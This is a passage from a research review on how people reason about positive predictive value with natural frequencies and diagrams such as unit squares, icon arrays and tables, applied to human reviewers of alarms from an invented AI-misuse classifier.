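Researchers have tested this by keeping the groups but replacing the counts with chances. For example, a request might have 100 chances in 1,000,000 of being harmful, with the classifier flagging it in 90 of those 100. Girotto and Gonzalez found that people did about as well with chances as with natural frequencies, which supports the nested-sets explanation. Gary Brase found that chances helped, but less than natural frequencies did. McDowell and Jacobs pooled the few studies available and estimated success rates of 40%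 for natural frequencies and 19% for chances, with wide margins of error. Making the groups clear seems to account for much of the benefit, and counting actual cases may add to it.

If people process natural frequencies automatically, their thinking skills shouldn't make much difference to their answers. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer used this prediction to compare the explanations in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?* and found that differences in how people process information did predict their answers. Supporters of nested sets take such results as a sign that people have to work out the groups deliberately. Brase replies that people with stronger skills are better at turning a written problem into counts, so the finding fits both explanations.

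The two explanations for why natural frequencies help differ less than they appear to. Cosmides and Tooby proposed that humans evolved a specialised mental mechanism for frequencies, but Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue mainly that natural frequencies simplify the calculation. McDowell and Jacobs conclude that, without the claims about evolution and types of thinking, the two explanations are much the same, because in both, natural frequencies make the structure of the problem clear and so simplify the calculation.

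The remaining disagreement matters to display designers mainly when they choose a diagram. If people are best at counting separate things, an icon array should work better than a unit square, which shows areas instead of items to count. If the main difficulty is seeing which groups are part of which, a unit square could work just as well. In that case, diagrams should also help people who have only percentages, and the meta-analysis suggests they do.

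The explanations also differ on what people carry over from one problem to the next. According to ecological rationality, someone who has practised with counts should do well on an unfamiliar problem if it is in counts or they can convert it into counts. According to nested sets, people carry over the pattern of groups, whatever the wording. Fenwick and colleagues describe a training experiment, led by Miroslav Sirota, in which some students learned with counts and others with chances. Afterwards the students solved 64% to 74% of the problems, and the wording they had learned with made no clear difference. This supports nested sets and suggests that staff who learned from one kind of display could cope with another, if they learn as those students did.

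Neither explanation suggests that natural frequencies would help much in cases with a lot of evidence. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage warn that their results apply to the simplest kind of problem, with two possibilities and one piece of evidence. Each further yes-or-no clue doubles the number of groups at the bottom of a natural-frequency tree, so ten clues would produce 2,048 groups. So natural frequencies could give a reviewer a starting estimate, but they couldn't practically show how to combine it with everything else the reviewer knows about the request and the account.

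### Why most people still get it wrong

Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, studied why most people still fail to solve a plain problem in natural frequencies. They found that many people turn the counts back into percentages. Given the numbers for the invented classifier, such a person might convert 90 out of 100 to 90% and 1,000 out of 999,900 to 0.1%. Those conversions are correct, but they bring back the harder problem that the counts were meant to avoid.

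Psychologists call sticking with a familiar method when an easier one is available an *Einstellung* effect. Staff who work with classifiers may be especially prone to it because they are used to seeing sensitivity and false-positive rates as percentages. This is a guess, since Weber and colleagues didn't study such staff.

Other people lose track of which group the question is about. The problem sorts requests into harmful and harmless, but the question is about flagged requests, so the reader has to regroup them. Fenwick and colleagues cite Talboy and Schneider, who found that nearly everyone who got the answer wrong had copied a number from the problem, such as the size of the whole population. Girotto and Gonzalez got better results by splitting the question in two, asking first how many people test positive and then how many of those have the disease. In experiments by Ottley and others,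 changes in wording alone raised the success rate from about 5% to over 40%. That gain is at least as large as the average benefit of natural frequencies, so bad wording could cancel the benefit of a good format.

The benefit also depends on numeracy, or skill with numbers. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave problems to 342 college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those with high numeracy. They concluded that even simple counts require a certain level of skill.

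The meta-analysis is less discouraging. Among less numerate people, the estimated success rate rises from 4% with percentages to 26% with natural frequencies. Among more numerate people, it rises from 15% to 51%. Which group benefits more depends partly on how you measure the benefit. The more numerate group gains more percentage points (36 against 22), but the less numerate group's odds of success improve by a larger factor (about 9 against 6). "More numerate" here usually means above the middle of a particular sample, and most of the samples were students, so it's hard to say where a biologist or engineer at an AI company would fall.

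Some people also accept the first answer that occurs to them without checking it. Psychologists call the habit of checking "cognitive reflection". In a study by Lesage and others, cognitive reflection and working memory predicted who got the right answer even when the problem used natural frequencies. In the invented example, 90% is a tempting wrong answer because the text includes the phrase "90 of the 100 harmful requests".

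In their 2026 review, Fenwick and colleagues think researchers have focused too much on which format works best. They treat natural frequencies as an aid for novices, who haven't yet learned other ways to solve the problem. A small minority of people can solve it in percentages without help, and training improves results in both formats. The review draws on a study by Woike and others, who analysed more than 10,000 answers to problems in percentages. Six rules accounted for about 64% of the answers. One was Bayes' theorem, and the other five were wrong. On this view, people have several methods, and experience affects which one they choose.

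If that is right, natural frequencies should help a reviewer with little statistical training more than a statistician. The evidence about statisticians is still limited. Fenwick and colleagues report that people with mathematical training can be very accurate with percentages, but they base this on their own unpublished work and call for direct comparisons between experts and novices.

### Exactly right or roughly right

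Nearly all the success rates above count only answers that are exactly right or very close. The correct PPV for the invented classifier is 8%, so answers of 15% and 99.9% would both be marked wrong. But someone who answered 15% has understood that most alarms are false, and would probably treat an alarm much like someone who knew the correct figure.

The success rates therefore don't show how much natural frequencies reduce the size of people's errors. Only one of the papers that McDowell and Jacobs collected used average error as its measure. The Salzburg data offer some indirect evidence, because fewer answers ignored the base rate when the problem was in natural frequencies. Some people who never reach the exact answer may still get closer to it, but the short problems show that they can also overcorrect and answer far too low.

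Some researchers mark more generously, accepting any answer within 5 percentage points of the correct one. That works reasonably well for a PPV of 50%, but not for a very small one. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the invented classifier's PPV is about 0.09%. An answer of 5% would be accepted, though it is more than 50 times the correct value. In an experiment on misuse alarms, it would be better to measure errors as ratios.

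Researchers can also give partial credit. In *Analyzing and supporting mental representations and strategies in solving Bayesian problems*, Sirock, Vogel and Seufert (2026) awarded one point each for the right numerator, the right denominator and relating the two correctly. Someone who answered "90 out of 1,000,000" for the invented classifier would get the numerator point but not the denominator point. Strict marking would count both that answer and "90%" as wrong, although the first person would ignore nearly every alarm and the second would believe nearly every alarm.

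## Do area-proportional displays help beyond the numbers?

In McDowell and Jacobs's meta-analysis, adding a diagram raised success rates by more than 20 percentage points. That is an average across types of diagram, so a designer can't use it to choose between a unit square, a grid of dots and a plain table. Area-proportional displays are appealing when harmful requests are rare, because the reader can see that one group is much bigger than another. But most also have other features that might account for the benefit, such as putting all the alarms side by side.

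### How to read the PPV from a picture

A unit square is easier to draw for a disease test than for the invented classifier. *The impact of visualization on flexible Bayesian reasoning* (Böcherer-Linder, Eichler and Vogel, 2017) illustrates the unit square with a disease that 10% of people have and a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Of 1,000 people, 100 are infected and 80 of them test positive, as do 90 of the 900 uninfected people. The positive predictive value (PPV) is therefore 80 out of 170, or 47%.

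In a unit square for this test, as in the one for the invented classifier, the widths show the base rate, the heights show the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, and the areas show how many people are in each group. If the square's sides are 10 centimetres long, the shaded area has 8 square centimetres of true positives and 9 of false positives, so the PPV is 8 out of 17. The unit squares in the experiments also had a count printed in each region, so a reader could ignore the areas and use only the numbers.

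In an Euler diagram, each group is a closed curve, and curves overlap where groups share members. Micallef, Dragicevic and Fekete (2012), in *Assessing the Effect of Visualizations on Bayesian Reasoning Through Crowdsourcing*, drew two area-proportional versions of the mammogram problem. In one, a large circle for 1,000 women contains a circle for the 10 with cancer and a circle for the 103 with a positive result. These two circles overlap in a region for the 8 women in both groups. The PPV is the overlap's share of the "positive" circle. The other version has separate circles for women with and without cancer, and an ellipse for positive results cuts across both. Unlike a unit square, neither version shows the sensitivity or the false-positive rate as a length, so the reader has to compare areas with curved edges.

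Their icon array for the same problem has 1,000 small circles, red for women with cancer and blue for women without it, with a black outline around each positive result. The reader counts the outlined circles and then the red ones among them. An icon array is also area-proportional, because every symbol is the same size, so a reader can compare the coloured areas instead of counting 103 circles.

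These displays therefore mix three properties: areas that match the numbers, separate items to count, and visible nesting. Nesting is visible when a display puts the members of a group together or connects them to the group with a line. For the PPV, the relevant group is everyone who tested positive. A tree diagram, the usual textbook picture, splits people into infected and uninfected and then splits each group by test result, so the positives end up on two separate branches. A double tree adds a second tree from below that starts with the test result, so it also shows all the positives as one group. An ordinary 2×2 table puts the positives in one row, but its cells stay the same size whatever numbers are in them.

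### A plain table does better than a unit square

*The Impact of Visualizing Nested Sets* compared unit squares with tree diagrams showing the same counts. In the first experiment, 148 students on a mathematics education course wrote fractions describing a collection of flowers. Both groups averaged 3.46 out of 4 on the four questions that followed the branches of the tree. The fifth question asked what share of the red flowers were carnations, which has the same structure as asking what share of alarms are real. On that question, 66% of students with the unit square answered correctly, compared with 38% of those with the tree.

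*The Impact of Visualizing Nested Sets* attributes the benefit to visible nesting, arguing that proportional areas should have helped with all five questions. That's reasonable, but students already answered more than 85% of the other four correctly, which left little room for area to help. In the second experiment, 143 engineering students solved four problems of the PPV kind and averaged 2.93 correct answers with the unit square and 1.72 with the tree. The unit square has both proportional area and visible nesting, while the tree has neither, so we can't tell from these scores how much each feature contributed.

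To separate them, Böcherer-Linder and Eichler (2019), in *How to Improve Performance in Bayesian Inference Tasks*, compared five displays. They gave 688 trainee primary teachers four problems each, with the counts for each group shown only on the display.

| Display | Areas match the numbers | Separate items to count | All positives shown as one group | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 table | No | No | Yes | 69.0% |
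| Icon array | Yes | Yes | Yes | 63.9% |
| Unit square | Yes | No | Yes | 56.5% |
| Double tree | No | No | Yes | 50.8% |
| Tree | No | No | No | 32.2% |

Böcherer-Linder and Eichler had predicted that the unit square would do better than the table, because it adds area to much the same layout. The unit square did worse by 12.5 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. The gap seemed to depend partly on a medical problem whose numbers were more lopsided than those in the other problems.

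The comparison isn't entirely fair to the unit square. Only 34% of the students had seen anything like it before, whereas 86% knew the table. The table also printed the total number of positives, which is the denominator of the PPV, while students using the unit square had to add it up themselves. Böcherer-Linder and Eichler doubt that this mattered, since an earlier unit square with column totals had produced similar results. But the columns of a unit square are the infected and the uninfected, so their totals don't give the number of positives.

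Familiarity with the displays can't explain the whole ranking. *Different Visualizations Cause Different Strategies When Dealing With Bayesian Situations* (Eichler, Böcherer-Linder and Vogel, 2020) reports that 98% of students knew the tree diagram, but it had the worst scores.

The icon array's advantage over the unit square is small and less certain. It was significant in a one-tailed test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test on the same data would give a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Both displays have proportional areas, so if the advantage is real, having separate items to count helps a little.

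Visible nesting has stronger support, although the double tree's lead of nearly 19 points over the tree has the same flaw as the table's lead over the unit square. In both comparisons, the better display also printed the total number of positives. The table and the double tree both print that total, and neither uses area, yet the table did 18 points better than the double tree. So layout itself seems to matter, though familiarity could also explain the difference, since only 28% of students knew the double tree.

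### Which wrong answers each display produces

Eichler and colleagues analysed the wrong answers of 540 students. The students appear to be largely the same people as in the five-display study, without the icon-array group, so the analysis helps explain the earlier scores but doesn't replicate them. Students wrote their answers as fractions, so the researchers could see which two groups they had compared. The main results are below, with each fraction converted to the answer it would give for the invented classifier. The percentages exclude blank answers.

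| Fraction | Answer for the invented classifier | Tree | Unit square | Double tree | 2×2 table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms out of all alarms (correct) | 8% | 37% | 57% | 55% | 72% |
| All harmful requests out of all alarms | 9% | 22% | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| True alarms out of all harmful requests (inverse fallacy) | 90% | 16% | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| True alarms out of all requests | 0.009% | 5% | 8% | 7% | 3% |

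Most of the unit square's advantage over the tree comes from the second row. Students with a tree often found the right denominator but then used all infected people as the numerator, including those who had tested negative. This mistake hardly matters for a classifier with high sensitivity, such as the invented one, where a reviewer who made it would answer 9% instead of 8%.

If both of those answers count as good enough, the tree's score rises to 59% and the unit square's to 62%. The 2×2 table still scores well above both, at 78%. This assumes that reviewers would make the same mistakes with the invented classifier's numbers as the students made with theirs, and they might not. For example, students rarely made the second-row mistake when it would have given a fraction above 1.

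The inverse fallacy is more worrying, because a reviewer who commits it would think nearly every alarm is real. It was only modestly less common with the unit square (12% of answers) than with the tree (16%).

Students with the unit square struggled mostly with the denominator, the total number of positives. Only 62% of their answers had the correct total, compared with 79% for the table. When they had the total right, they also got the fraction right 92% of the time. Eichler and colleagues suggest that training with unit squares should focus on finding the total. A display could also print the total, with a label such as "1,090 alarms" next to the shaded region.

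### What happens when the base rate changes?

Reviewers will seldom have to write a fraction, but they may well have to account for a change in traffic, for example when a classifier starts screening a new product where misuse is rarer.

Böcherer-Linder and colleagues tested something close to this, apparently with the same 148 and 143 students as in the first comparison of unit squares and trees. Each student saw one diagram, imagined that the next group contained more infected people, and had to say whether the share of positives who were infected would get bigger, get smaller or stay the same. Other questions were about shares that don't depend on the base rate, such as the share of infected people who test positive.

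| | Unit square | Tree | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, out of 12 | 6.58 | 5.57 | 4 |
| Second study, out of 9 | 6.86 | 5.96 | 3 |

The unit square led to about one extra correct answer in each study. In the second, it helped most with the shares that stay constant when the base rate changes. This fits how the display works, because a higher base rate widens the infected strip but leaves the height of the shading in each strip the same. In a tree, only the numbers change.

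This is the best case for area in the studies with students, but the comparison was again with a tree, so area and nesting are still confounded. Böcherer-Linder and Eichler later predicted that area would help with this kind of question. To test that, they would need to compare the unit square with a 2×2 table. The questions also covered only the direction of a change. A reviewer who knows that the PPV falls when misuse becomes rarer may still not expect it to fall from 8% to below 0.1% when the base rate drops a hundredfold.

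### When the numbers are in the text

Students on a mathematics course may be more patient with diagrams than most people. Micallef and colleagues instead recruited 168 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. The participants had a median age of 29 and more varied backgrounds than the usual student sample. Each solved three problems written in natural frequencies. One group of 24 saw only the text. Six other groups of 24 saw the same text with one of six diagrams below it: the two Euler diagrams, the icon array, and three combinations of curves and dots.

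None of the diagrams produced a measurable benefit. People with text alone got 6% of the answers exactly right, and the groups with diagrams got between 7% and 21%. The seven groups didn't differ significantly on the main measure, which was how many times too high or too low an answer was. With so few people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. People spent less than half as long reading the Euler diagram with separate circles for women with and without cancer as they spent on the one with a single large circle, and were no less accurate. The shorter reading time matters if reviewers have only seconds for each alarm.

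Most participants were at least reasonably confident in their answers, but their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. In a follow-up questionnaire, 89% of the 53 respondents said they had used the diagrams. But a few had ignored them because the text already gave the numbers, and others distrusted them because experimenters sometimes draw diagrams wrongly on purpose.

Micallef and colleagues suspected that numbers in the text were encouraging people to attempt calculations and get them wrong. In a second experiment, they gave the mammogram problem to 480 new participants, 120 in each of four groups. The diagram combined area-proportional curves with scattered dots. One version of the text explained which dots to compare, and another replaced every number with a phrase such as "a small minority of women". (The errors and directions below are converted from the logarithms in the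 original.)

| Version | Exact answers | Median error | Direction of the median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 3.3% | Wrong by a factor of 7.8 | About right |
| Text and diagram | 5.0% | Wrong by a factor of 7.8 | 3.9 times too low |
| Text that refers to the diagram | 5.0% | Wrong by a factor of 7.8 | 3.1 times too low |
| Text without numbers, and diagram | 0.8% | Wrong by a factor of 2.6 | About right |

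Without numbers, only one person found the exact answer, by taking a screenshot and marking off the dots while counting them. But the typical error was far smaller than with numbers. For somebody deciding how seriously to take an alarm, a rough estimate from a picture may be better than a failed calculation.

The diagrams may also have changed the direction of the errors. A factor of 7.8 is exactly how far off you would be if you answered 1%, the base rate, when the correct answer is 7.8%. The inverse fallacy gives 80%, about ten times too high. Micallef and colleagues noticed that answers about ten times too high seemed less common with a diagram, and answers about ten times too low seemed more common. The diagrams may therefore have reduced base-rate neglect without making the typical answer more accurate, because people overcorrected. Reviewers who reacted the same way would dismiss alarms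 that deserved attention.

This experiment can't show which property of the diagram helped after the numbers were removed, because the diagram combined proportional areas, countable dots and visible nesting.

The text may also explain part of the gap between these results and the students' much better ones. The students had to use the display because only it gave the counts, whereas the crowdworkers' diagrams had no numbers. In research by Karin Binder and others, cited in *The Impact of Visualizing Nested Sets*, repeating the statistics in the text made no difference when a diagram already showed them. If that holds here, printing the counts on the display may matter more than removing them from the text.

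### Text with pictures, and pictures that respond

More recent experiments give less reason to worry about combining text with a visualization. Bancilhon, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, gave crowdworkers natural frequencies in text, an icon array or both, and asked the question in two steps, as Girotto and Gonzalez had done.

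In the first experiment, 32% of people who had only text gave exact answers, compared with 43% for the icon array and 49% for both together. Those differences could have been due to chance, but the errors were significantly smaller with either version that included the picture. The typical answer was wrong by a factor of 1.7 with text alone, 1.25 with the icon array and 1.05 with both. In the second experiment, exact answers rose from 22% with text to 47% with the icon array, and this time the difference was significant. (These figures are for people who had nothing else to do at the same time.)

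The icon array mainly helped people with low working memory, who could hold less information in mind at once. In the first experiment, they made smaller errors with the icon array than with text, while people with high working memory did about equally well with every version. To imitate divided attention, Bancilhon and colleagues also asked some people to remember a pattern of dots while they solved the problem. This extra task made no difference, perhaps because the pattern was too easy or because people wrote it down. The experiments therefore don't show whether a picture helps someone who is busy with other things, as a reviewer often would be.

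Spatial ability may matter as well. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to imagine folding and unfolding a piece of paper. People who did well on this test also gave more accurate answers in the first experiment by Bancilhon and colleagues. They also cite an earlier study in which people with high spatial ability did better with a picture alone than with text alone. But Micallef and colleagues found almost no relationship between spatial ability and accuracy, so a company couldn't safely use the test to decide who gets which display.

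Making the picture interactive doesn't seem to help. Mosca, Ottley and Chang (2021), in *Does Interaction Improve Bayesian Reasoning with Visualization?*, added checkboxes to an icon array so that users could hide the groups they didn't need. Of 472 crowdworkers, 53% of those with checkboxes answered correctly, compared with 57% of those with a static picture. More than half of the people with checkboxes never used them. Those who used them were right 70% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't, but people who use the checkboxes may also try harder.

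A second experiment with 1,980 people tested five kinds of interaction, including dragging labels onto the picture and highlighting part of it when the user pointed at the matching text. None did significantly better than the static version. People with high spatial ability did worse with highlighting than with the static version, by somewhere between 9 and 30 percentage points. The static group in that comparison came from the first experiment, which had different pay and instructions, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

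All five features only hid, highlighted or labelled information that was already on the screen. A slider that let reviewers adjust the base rate and see how the PPV changes would be a different kind of tool, so the results from Mosca and colleagues don't count against it. Böcherer-Linder and colleagues recommend something similar for teaching.

### What does area itself add?

There is little evidence that area helps people calculate the PPV from printed counts. The comparison that comes closest to isolating area is between the unit square and the 2×2 table, and people did better with the table. Familiarity and the printed total may explain that difference, but even without them there would be no evidence that the unit square was better. Böcherer-Linder and Eichler also cite a training study in which people who learned with unit squares did about as well as those who learned with tables. Micallef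 and colleagues tested three combinations of curves and dots, of which only one was exactly area-proportional. Errors didn't differ significantly among the three, though the groups were small.

There is better evidence that visible nesting helps, including a comparison that kept area the same. Mosca and colleagues arranged identical symbols either in groups or at random. In their larger experiment, the share of correct answers was between 2 and 12 percentage points higher with the grouped version. The arrangement made a clear difference only for people with low spatial ability. The smaller experiment found no significant difference.

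It's harder to say how much a reviewer would gain by switching from percentages to a unit square with counts, because none of these experiments had a group that read the problem in percentages. Only Micallef and colleagues and Bancilhon and colleagues included text-only groups, and those groups read natural frequencies. The studies of unit squares, trees and tables had no text-only group, so we can use them to rank the displays but not to measure how much any display improves on a well-written sentence.

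Older studies only partly fill the gap. Micallef and colleagues describe an experiment by Steven Sloman and others in which 48% of people solved a problem stated in percentages with an Euler diagram and 20% without one, but each group had only 25 people. When Gary Brase ran a similar comparison with natural frequencies and nearly 100 people in each group, the success rate was about 35% with or without the diagram. Counts and diagrams may both make the nesting clear, so people who already have one would gain less from the other. But neither study drew its areas exactly to scale. *The Impact of Visualizing Nested Sets* also cites two other studies in which diagrams labelled with percentages helped little or not at all.

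Area-proportional displays may help more when people estimate than when they calculate. Crowdworkers made smaller errors when they had to judge the answer by eye, and students with a unit square were slightly better at predicting the effect of a new base rate. Both tasks are closer to a reviewer's work than writing an exact fraction is, but neither experiment compared an area-proportional display with a plain table. On this evidence, a company that wants its reviewers to calculate the PPV correctly has more reason to give them a table that shows the total number of alarms.

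## Do the displays still work when harmful requests are very rare?

Eddy's mammogram problem, which Micallef and colleagues used to test their diagrams, has a base rate of 1%. Harmful requests are a hundred times rarer in the invented classifier's traffic, and some kinds of misuse may be rarer still. People may find such small numbers harder to reason with, but the experiments suggest that this problem is minor. It is much harder to avoid a second problem, which is that in a diagram drawn to scale, the area for harmful requests may be too small to see.

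### Counts still help with rare events

Some of the earliest natural-frequency problems were about very rare events. The 15 problems in the Salzburg experiment in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* had base rates from 80% down to 1 in 20,000, and four were below 1 in 4,000. The psychologists Mellers and McGraw later proposed that natural frequencies help most when at least one event in the problem has a probability of 5% or less. In their own experiment, natural frequencies had almost no advantage in a taxi-accident problem with a base rate of 15%.

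Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), in *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning*, sorted the Salzburg results by base rate and found that natural frequencies helped with both rare and common events, except in the taxi problem. If anything, students solved slightly fewer of the problems about rare events, whichever format they read.

In *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences*, Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage (2015) combined the Salzburg data with answers from 440 business students and managers, for a total of 1,773 answers to 19 problems. People found the correct answer 38.5% of the time with natural frequencies and 16.9% with percentages or probabilities. Again, they tended to give fewer correct answers at low base rates. The size of the PPV made no difference, so people were about as likely to find an answer of 0.03% as one of 92%.

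Some of those successes may reflect lenient scoring, because Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage accepted any answer within one percentage point of the correct one. That margin is loose for a PPV of 0.03% but matters less for the HIV problem, where the PPV is 9%.

About 10% of people gave the sensitivity as their answer when shown percentages, and 12% did when shown natural frequencies, so natural frequencies didn't reduce the plainest form of the inverse fallacy. But half of the answers came from the four business problems, which had base rates between 20% and 60%, so this may not hold for rare events.

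The closest match to a misuse classifier comes from prenatal screening. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, West and Brase (2023) gave 399 students, and then 429 people recruited online, one problem each about a test for one of three genetic conditions. The numbers came from published sources on real tests.

| Condition | Base rate | False-positive rate | PPV | Correct with percentages (students, online) | Correct with natural frequencies (students, online) |
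|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trisomy 21 | 1 in 500 | 5.9% | 2.5% | 1.5%, 0% | 27%, 37% |
| DiGeorge syndrome | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5% | 7% | 0%, 1.5% | 29%, 39% |
| Trisomy 13 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.1% | 16% | 0%, 0% | 28%, 40% |

The trisomy 13 test is very similar to the invented classifier. It detects 11 of 12 affected pregnancies and wrongly flags about 0.1% of the others. Its base rate is twice the classifier's, so its PPV is 16% instead of 8%.

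People did no worse with the rarest condition than with the most common one. Each group had only about 70 people, though, so the experiments could have missed a drop of several points, and the false-positive rate changed along with the base rate. The measured gap between the two formats is probably too large, because everybody had to answer in counts and people who read percentages had to convert them first. Everybody also saw a tree diagram of the key numbers, so the scores reflect the text and diagram together.

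Skill with numbers mattered far more than rarity. Among online participants who read natural frequencies, 10.5% of those with low numeracy answered correctly, compared with 62.5% of those with high numeracy.

None of these experiments tested a base rate below 1 in 20,000. Counts can express lower rates, but they need a larger population. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000,000, a million requests would contain 0.9 true alarms, so the text would have to describe ten million requests, with 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Awkward totals are easy to round. In the HIV problem, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage wrote "1,000 out of 1,000,000" for the uninfected people, although there were 999,900 of them. The same rounding would barely change the invented classifier's PPV.

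### Rare, serious and about one person

Rare events often come with other features that could make a problem harder. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage noted whether each of their 19 problems was about a departure from the normal state of affairs, whether the stakes were high, and whether it focused on one individual or on the overall numbers. These features tended to occur together. The average base rate was 3.4% in problems about a departure from normal and 35.1% in the others.

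A misuse alarm has all of these features, and the focus on an individual may matter most. When the story centred on one person, people gave higher estimates and found the correct answer less often, even though the correct answers were about the same size. This happened more with percentages than with natural frequencies. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage suggest drawing attention to the numbers instead of the individual. A reviewer could do this by asking how many of the 1,090 flagged requests are harmful before asking about the one on the screen.

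The evidence for this is weak. Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage looked for these patterns after the fact, in problems that differed in many ways at once. Most of the differences in how people solved the problems were only about five percentage points.

### A tenth of a pixel

If a screen shows the running example's unit square at 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each request gets one pixel instead of one square millimetre. The harmful strip is then a tenth of a pixel wide, and the false alarms fill a single row along the bottom.

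The strip should be a tenth of a pixel wide, which no screen can draw. If the software rounds the width down to zero, the strip disappears and every alarm looks false. If it rounds up to one pixel, the strip is ten times too wide, so true alarms cover 900 pixels and false alarms cover 999. The picture then shows a PPV of 47%, which would be correct for a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Some programs would instead tint the first column of pixels at a tenth of full strength. That keeps the proportions right mathematically, but nobody could judge an area from the tint.

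At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the square must be 10,000 pixels wide for the strip showing harmful requests to be one pixel wide. On a monitor with four pixels to the millimetre, that is 2.5 metres. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the square would be 250 metres wide.

The mammogram problem has nearly the same PPV but is easy to draw. In the same 1,000-pixel square, the strip for women with cancer is 10 pixels wide, the true positives cover 8,000 pixels and the false positives cover about 95,000. A diagram that works for mammograms could therefore be useless for a misuse classifier.

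Icon arrays have a similar problem. With one icon per request, the running example needs a million icons. If each icon and its margin took up 6 by 6 pixels, a square array would be 6,000 pixels across. A typical icon array in medicine shows 100 human figures (Nguyen, 2026, *Beyond Fracture Probability*), which is too few to show a group that makes up 0.01% of the total. *Graphical Perception of Icon Arrays versus Bar Charts for Value Comparisons* (Kandel, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that icon arrays helped people compare risks, but the values ran from 0 to 100 and the charts were 460 pixels across.

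You could shrink the population a little, to an array of 10,000 icons with one harmful request, which the classifier flags, and ten false alarms. This fits on a screen as a 100-by-100 grid, and its PPV of 9% is close enough. A smaller array wouldn't work because it would contain less than one harmful request. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the smallest possible array has a million icons.

*The Impact of Visualizing Nested Sets* acknowledges that extremely low base rates are difficult for any display that matches areas to data. This difficulty may already have appeared in the five-display study, where Böcherer-Linder and Eichler suspected that the test problem with the most lopsided numbers had helped the table beat the unit square. Sirock and colleagues designed a follow-up with 66 students, but its problems are of comparable difficulty, so it is unlikely to show what happens as the numbers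 become more extreme.

### What each remedy gives up

A larger population helps the text but not the unit square, because the harmful strip is one ten-thousandth of the square's width whether the square represents a million requests or a billion.

A magnified inset can still show roughly what share of alarms are true. Enlarging the bottom-left corner of the square, 10 pixels by 10, a hundredfold in each direction makes the harmful strip 10 pixels wide and the row of false alarms 100 pixels high. The harmful strip is shaded to the top of the inset, so true alarms cover 10,000 pixels, while false alarms cover 99,000. True alarms therefore make up about 9% of the shaded area, close to the correct 8%. A corner 20 or 100 pixels wide would give about the same answer, because the ratio of the two shaded areas in a square corner is roughly the ratio of the base rate to the false-positive rate. The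 "quick-and-clean" shortcut uses the same ratio.

The inset shows the wrong base rate. In it, 1% of requests appear to be harmful, and the classifier appears to flag all of those and 10% of the harmless ones. These figures are close to those in the mammogram problem. Anyone who mistook the inset for the whole display would think misuse was a hundred times more common than it is.

Enlarging only the harmful strip would be much worse. At 10 pixels wide, it would contain 9,000 pixels of true alarms beside 990 pixels of false ones, and the picture would show a PPV of 90%.

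A logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the number by the same amount, can fit 90 and 1,000,000 on one chart. If every factor of ten takes up 100 pixels and the axis starts at 1, the bar for all requests is 600 pixels long, the bar for false alarms is 300 and the bar for true alarms is about 195. All three bars are visible, but the true alarms look about two-thirds as numerous as the false ones when they are actually less than a tenth as numerous. Readers who know the scale can correct for this, but the main advantage of a picture drawn to scale is that they don't have to.

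The 1,090 alarms on their own are easy to display. A grid of 33 by 33 icons holds all but one of them, and a reader could see at a glance that 90 are a different colour. The areas are in proportion and the icons can be counted. But the grid only shows the PPV, which a company has to know before it can draw the grid.

An array of only the alarms also leaves out the 998,910 requests that the classifier didn't flag. Nguyen credits icon arrays with reducing denominator neglect, the habit of looking at the number of affected people and ignoring the total. An array of alarms shows the right total for the PPV, but the reader can't see how rare harmful requests are or why a change in traffic would change the PPV. A reviewer who only needs a starting estimate may not mind, but a sentence such as "90 of these 1,090 alarms were real" would give the same estimate.

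For extreme base rates, *The Impact of Visualizing Nested Sets* recommends displays that show the numbers without proportional areas, such as a tree diagram with counts. Trees and 2×2 tables can both hold numbers of any size, but the tree had the worst scores of the five displays that Böcherer-Linder and Eichler compared, and the table had the best. The researchers also note that a rough unit square, not drawn to scale, can still teach people how the groups fit together. It is therefore a reasonable sketch for training, as long as nobody reads the PPV from its areas.

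### Cascades make harmful requests less rare

The strip is this thin only if the square starts with all traffic. Suppose the first stage of a cascade passes on 5.5% of requests, as in Anthropic's December 2025 trial, and lets every harmful one through to the second stage. The second stage then receives 55,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. If it goes on to produce the usual 1,090 alarms, the numbers look like this:

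| Stage | Requests it receives | Harmful requests | Base rate | Harmful strip in a 1,000-pixel square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 pixels |
| Second classifier | 55,000 | 100 | 1 in 550 | 1.8 pixels |
| Reviewer | 1,090 | 90 | about 1 in 12 | 83 pixels |

A unit square for the second stage is just about possible, and one for the reviewer is easy. But the reviewer's base rate is the PPV of the earlier classifiers, so drawing a square that starts there requires already knowing the answer to the original question. The square could still help with a later question, such as how many of the cases that reviewers send to an investigator are real.

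Starting at the second stage also makes the base rate easier to estimate. A random sample of 10,000 requests from all traffic would contain about one harmful request, whereas a sample of the same size from the second stage would contain about 18. But the second-stage sample can't include harmful requests that the first stage missed. If the first stage lost 20 of the 100 harmful requests, the base rate at the second stage would be about 1 in 690, and staff couldn't detect the loss from the second stage's traffic.

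### Two stages can make the same mistake

The second stage may not be an independent check, because both classifiers may wrongly flag the same requests. If their mistakes were independent, and the second classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests in ordinary traffic, it would also flag about 55 of the 54,900 harmless requests that reach it. With 90 true alarms, the PPV would be 62%.

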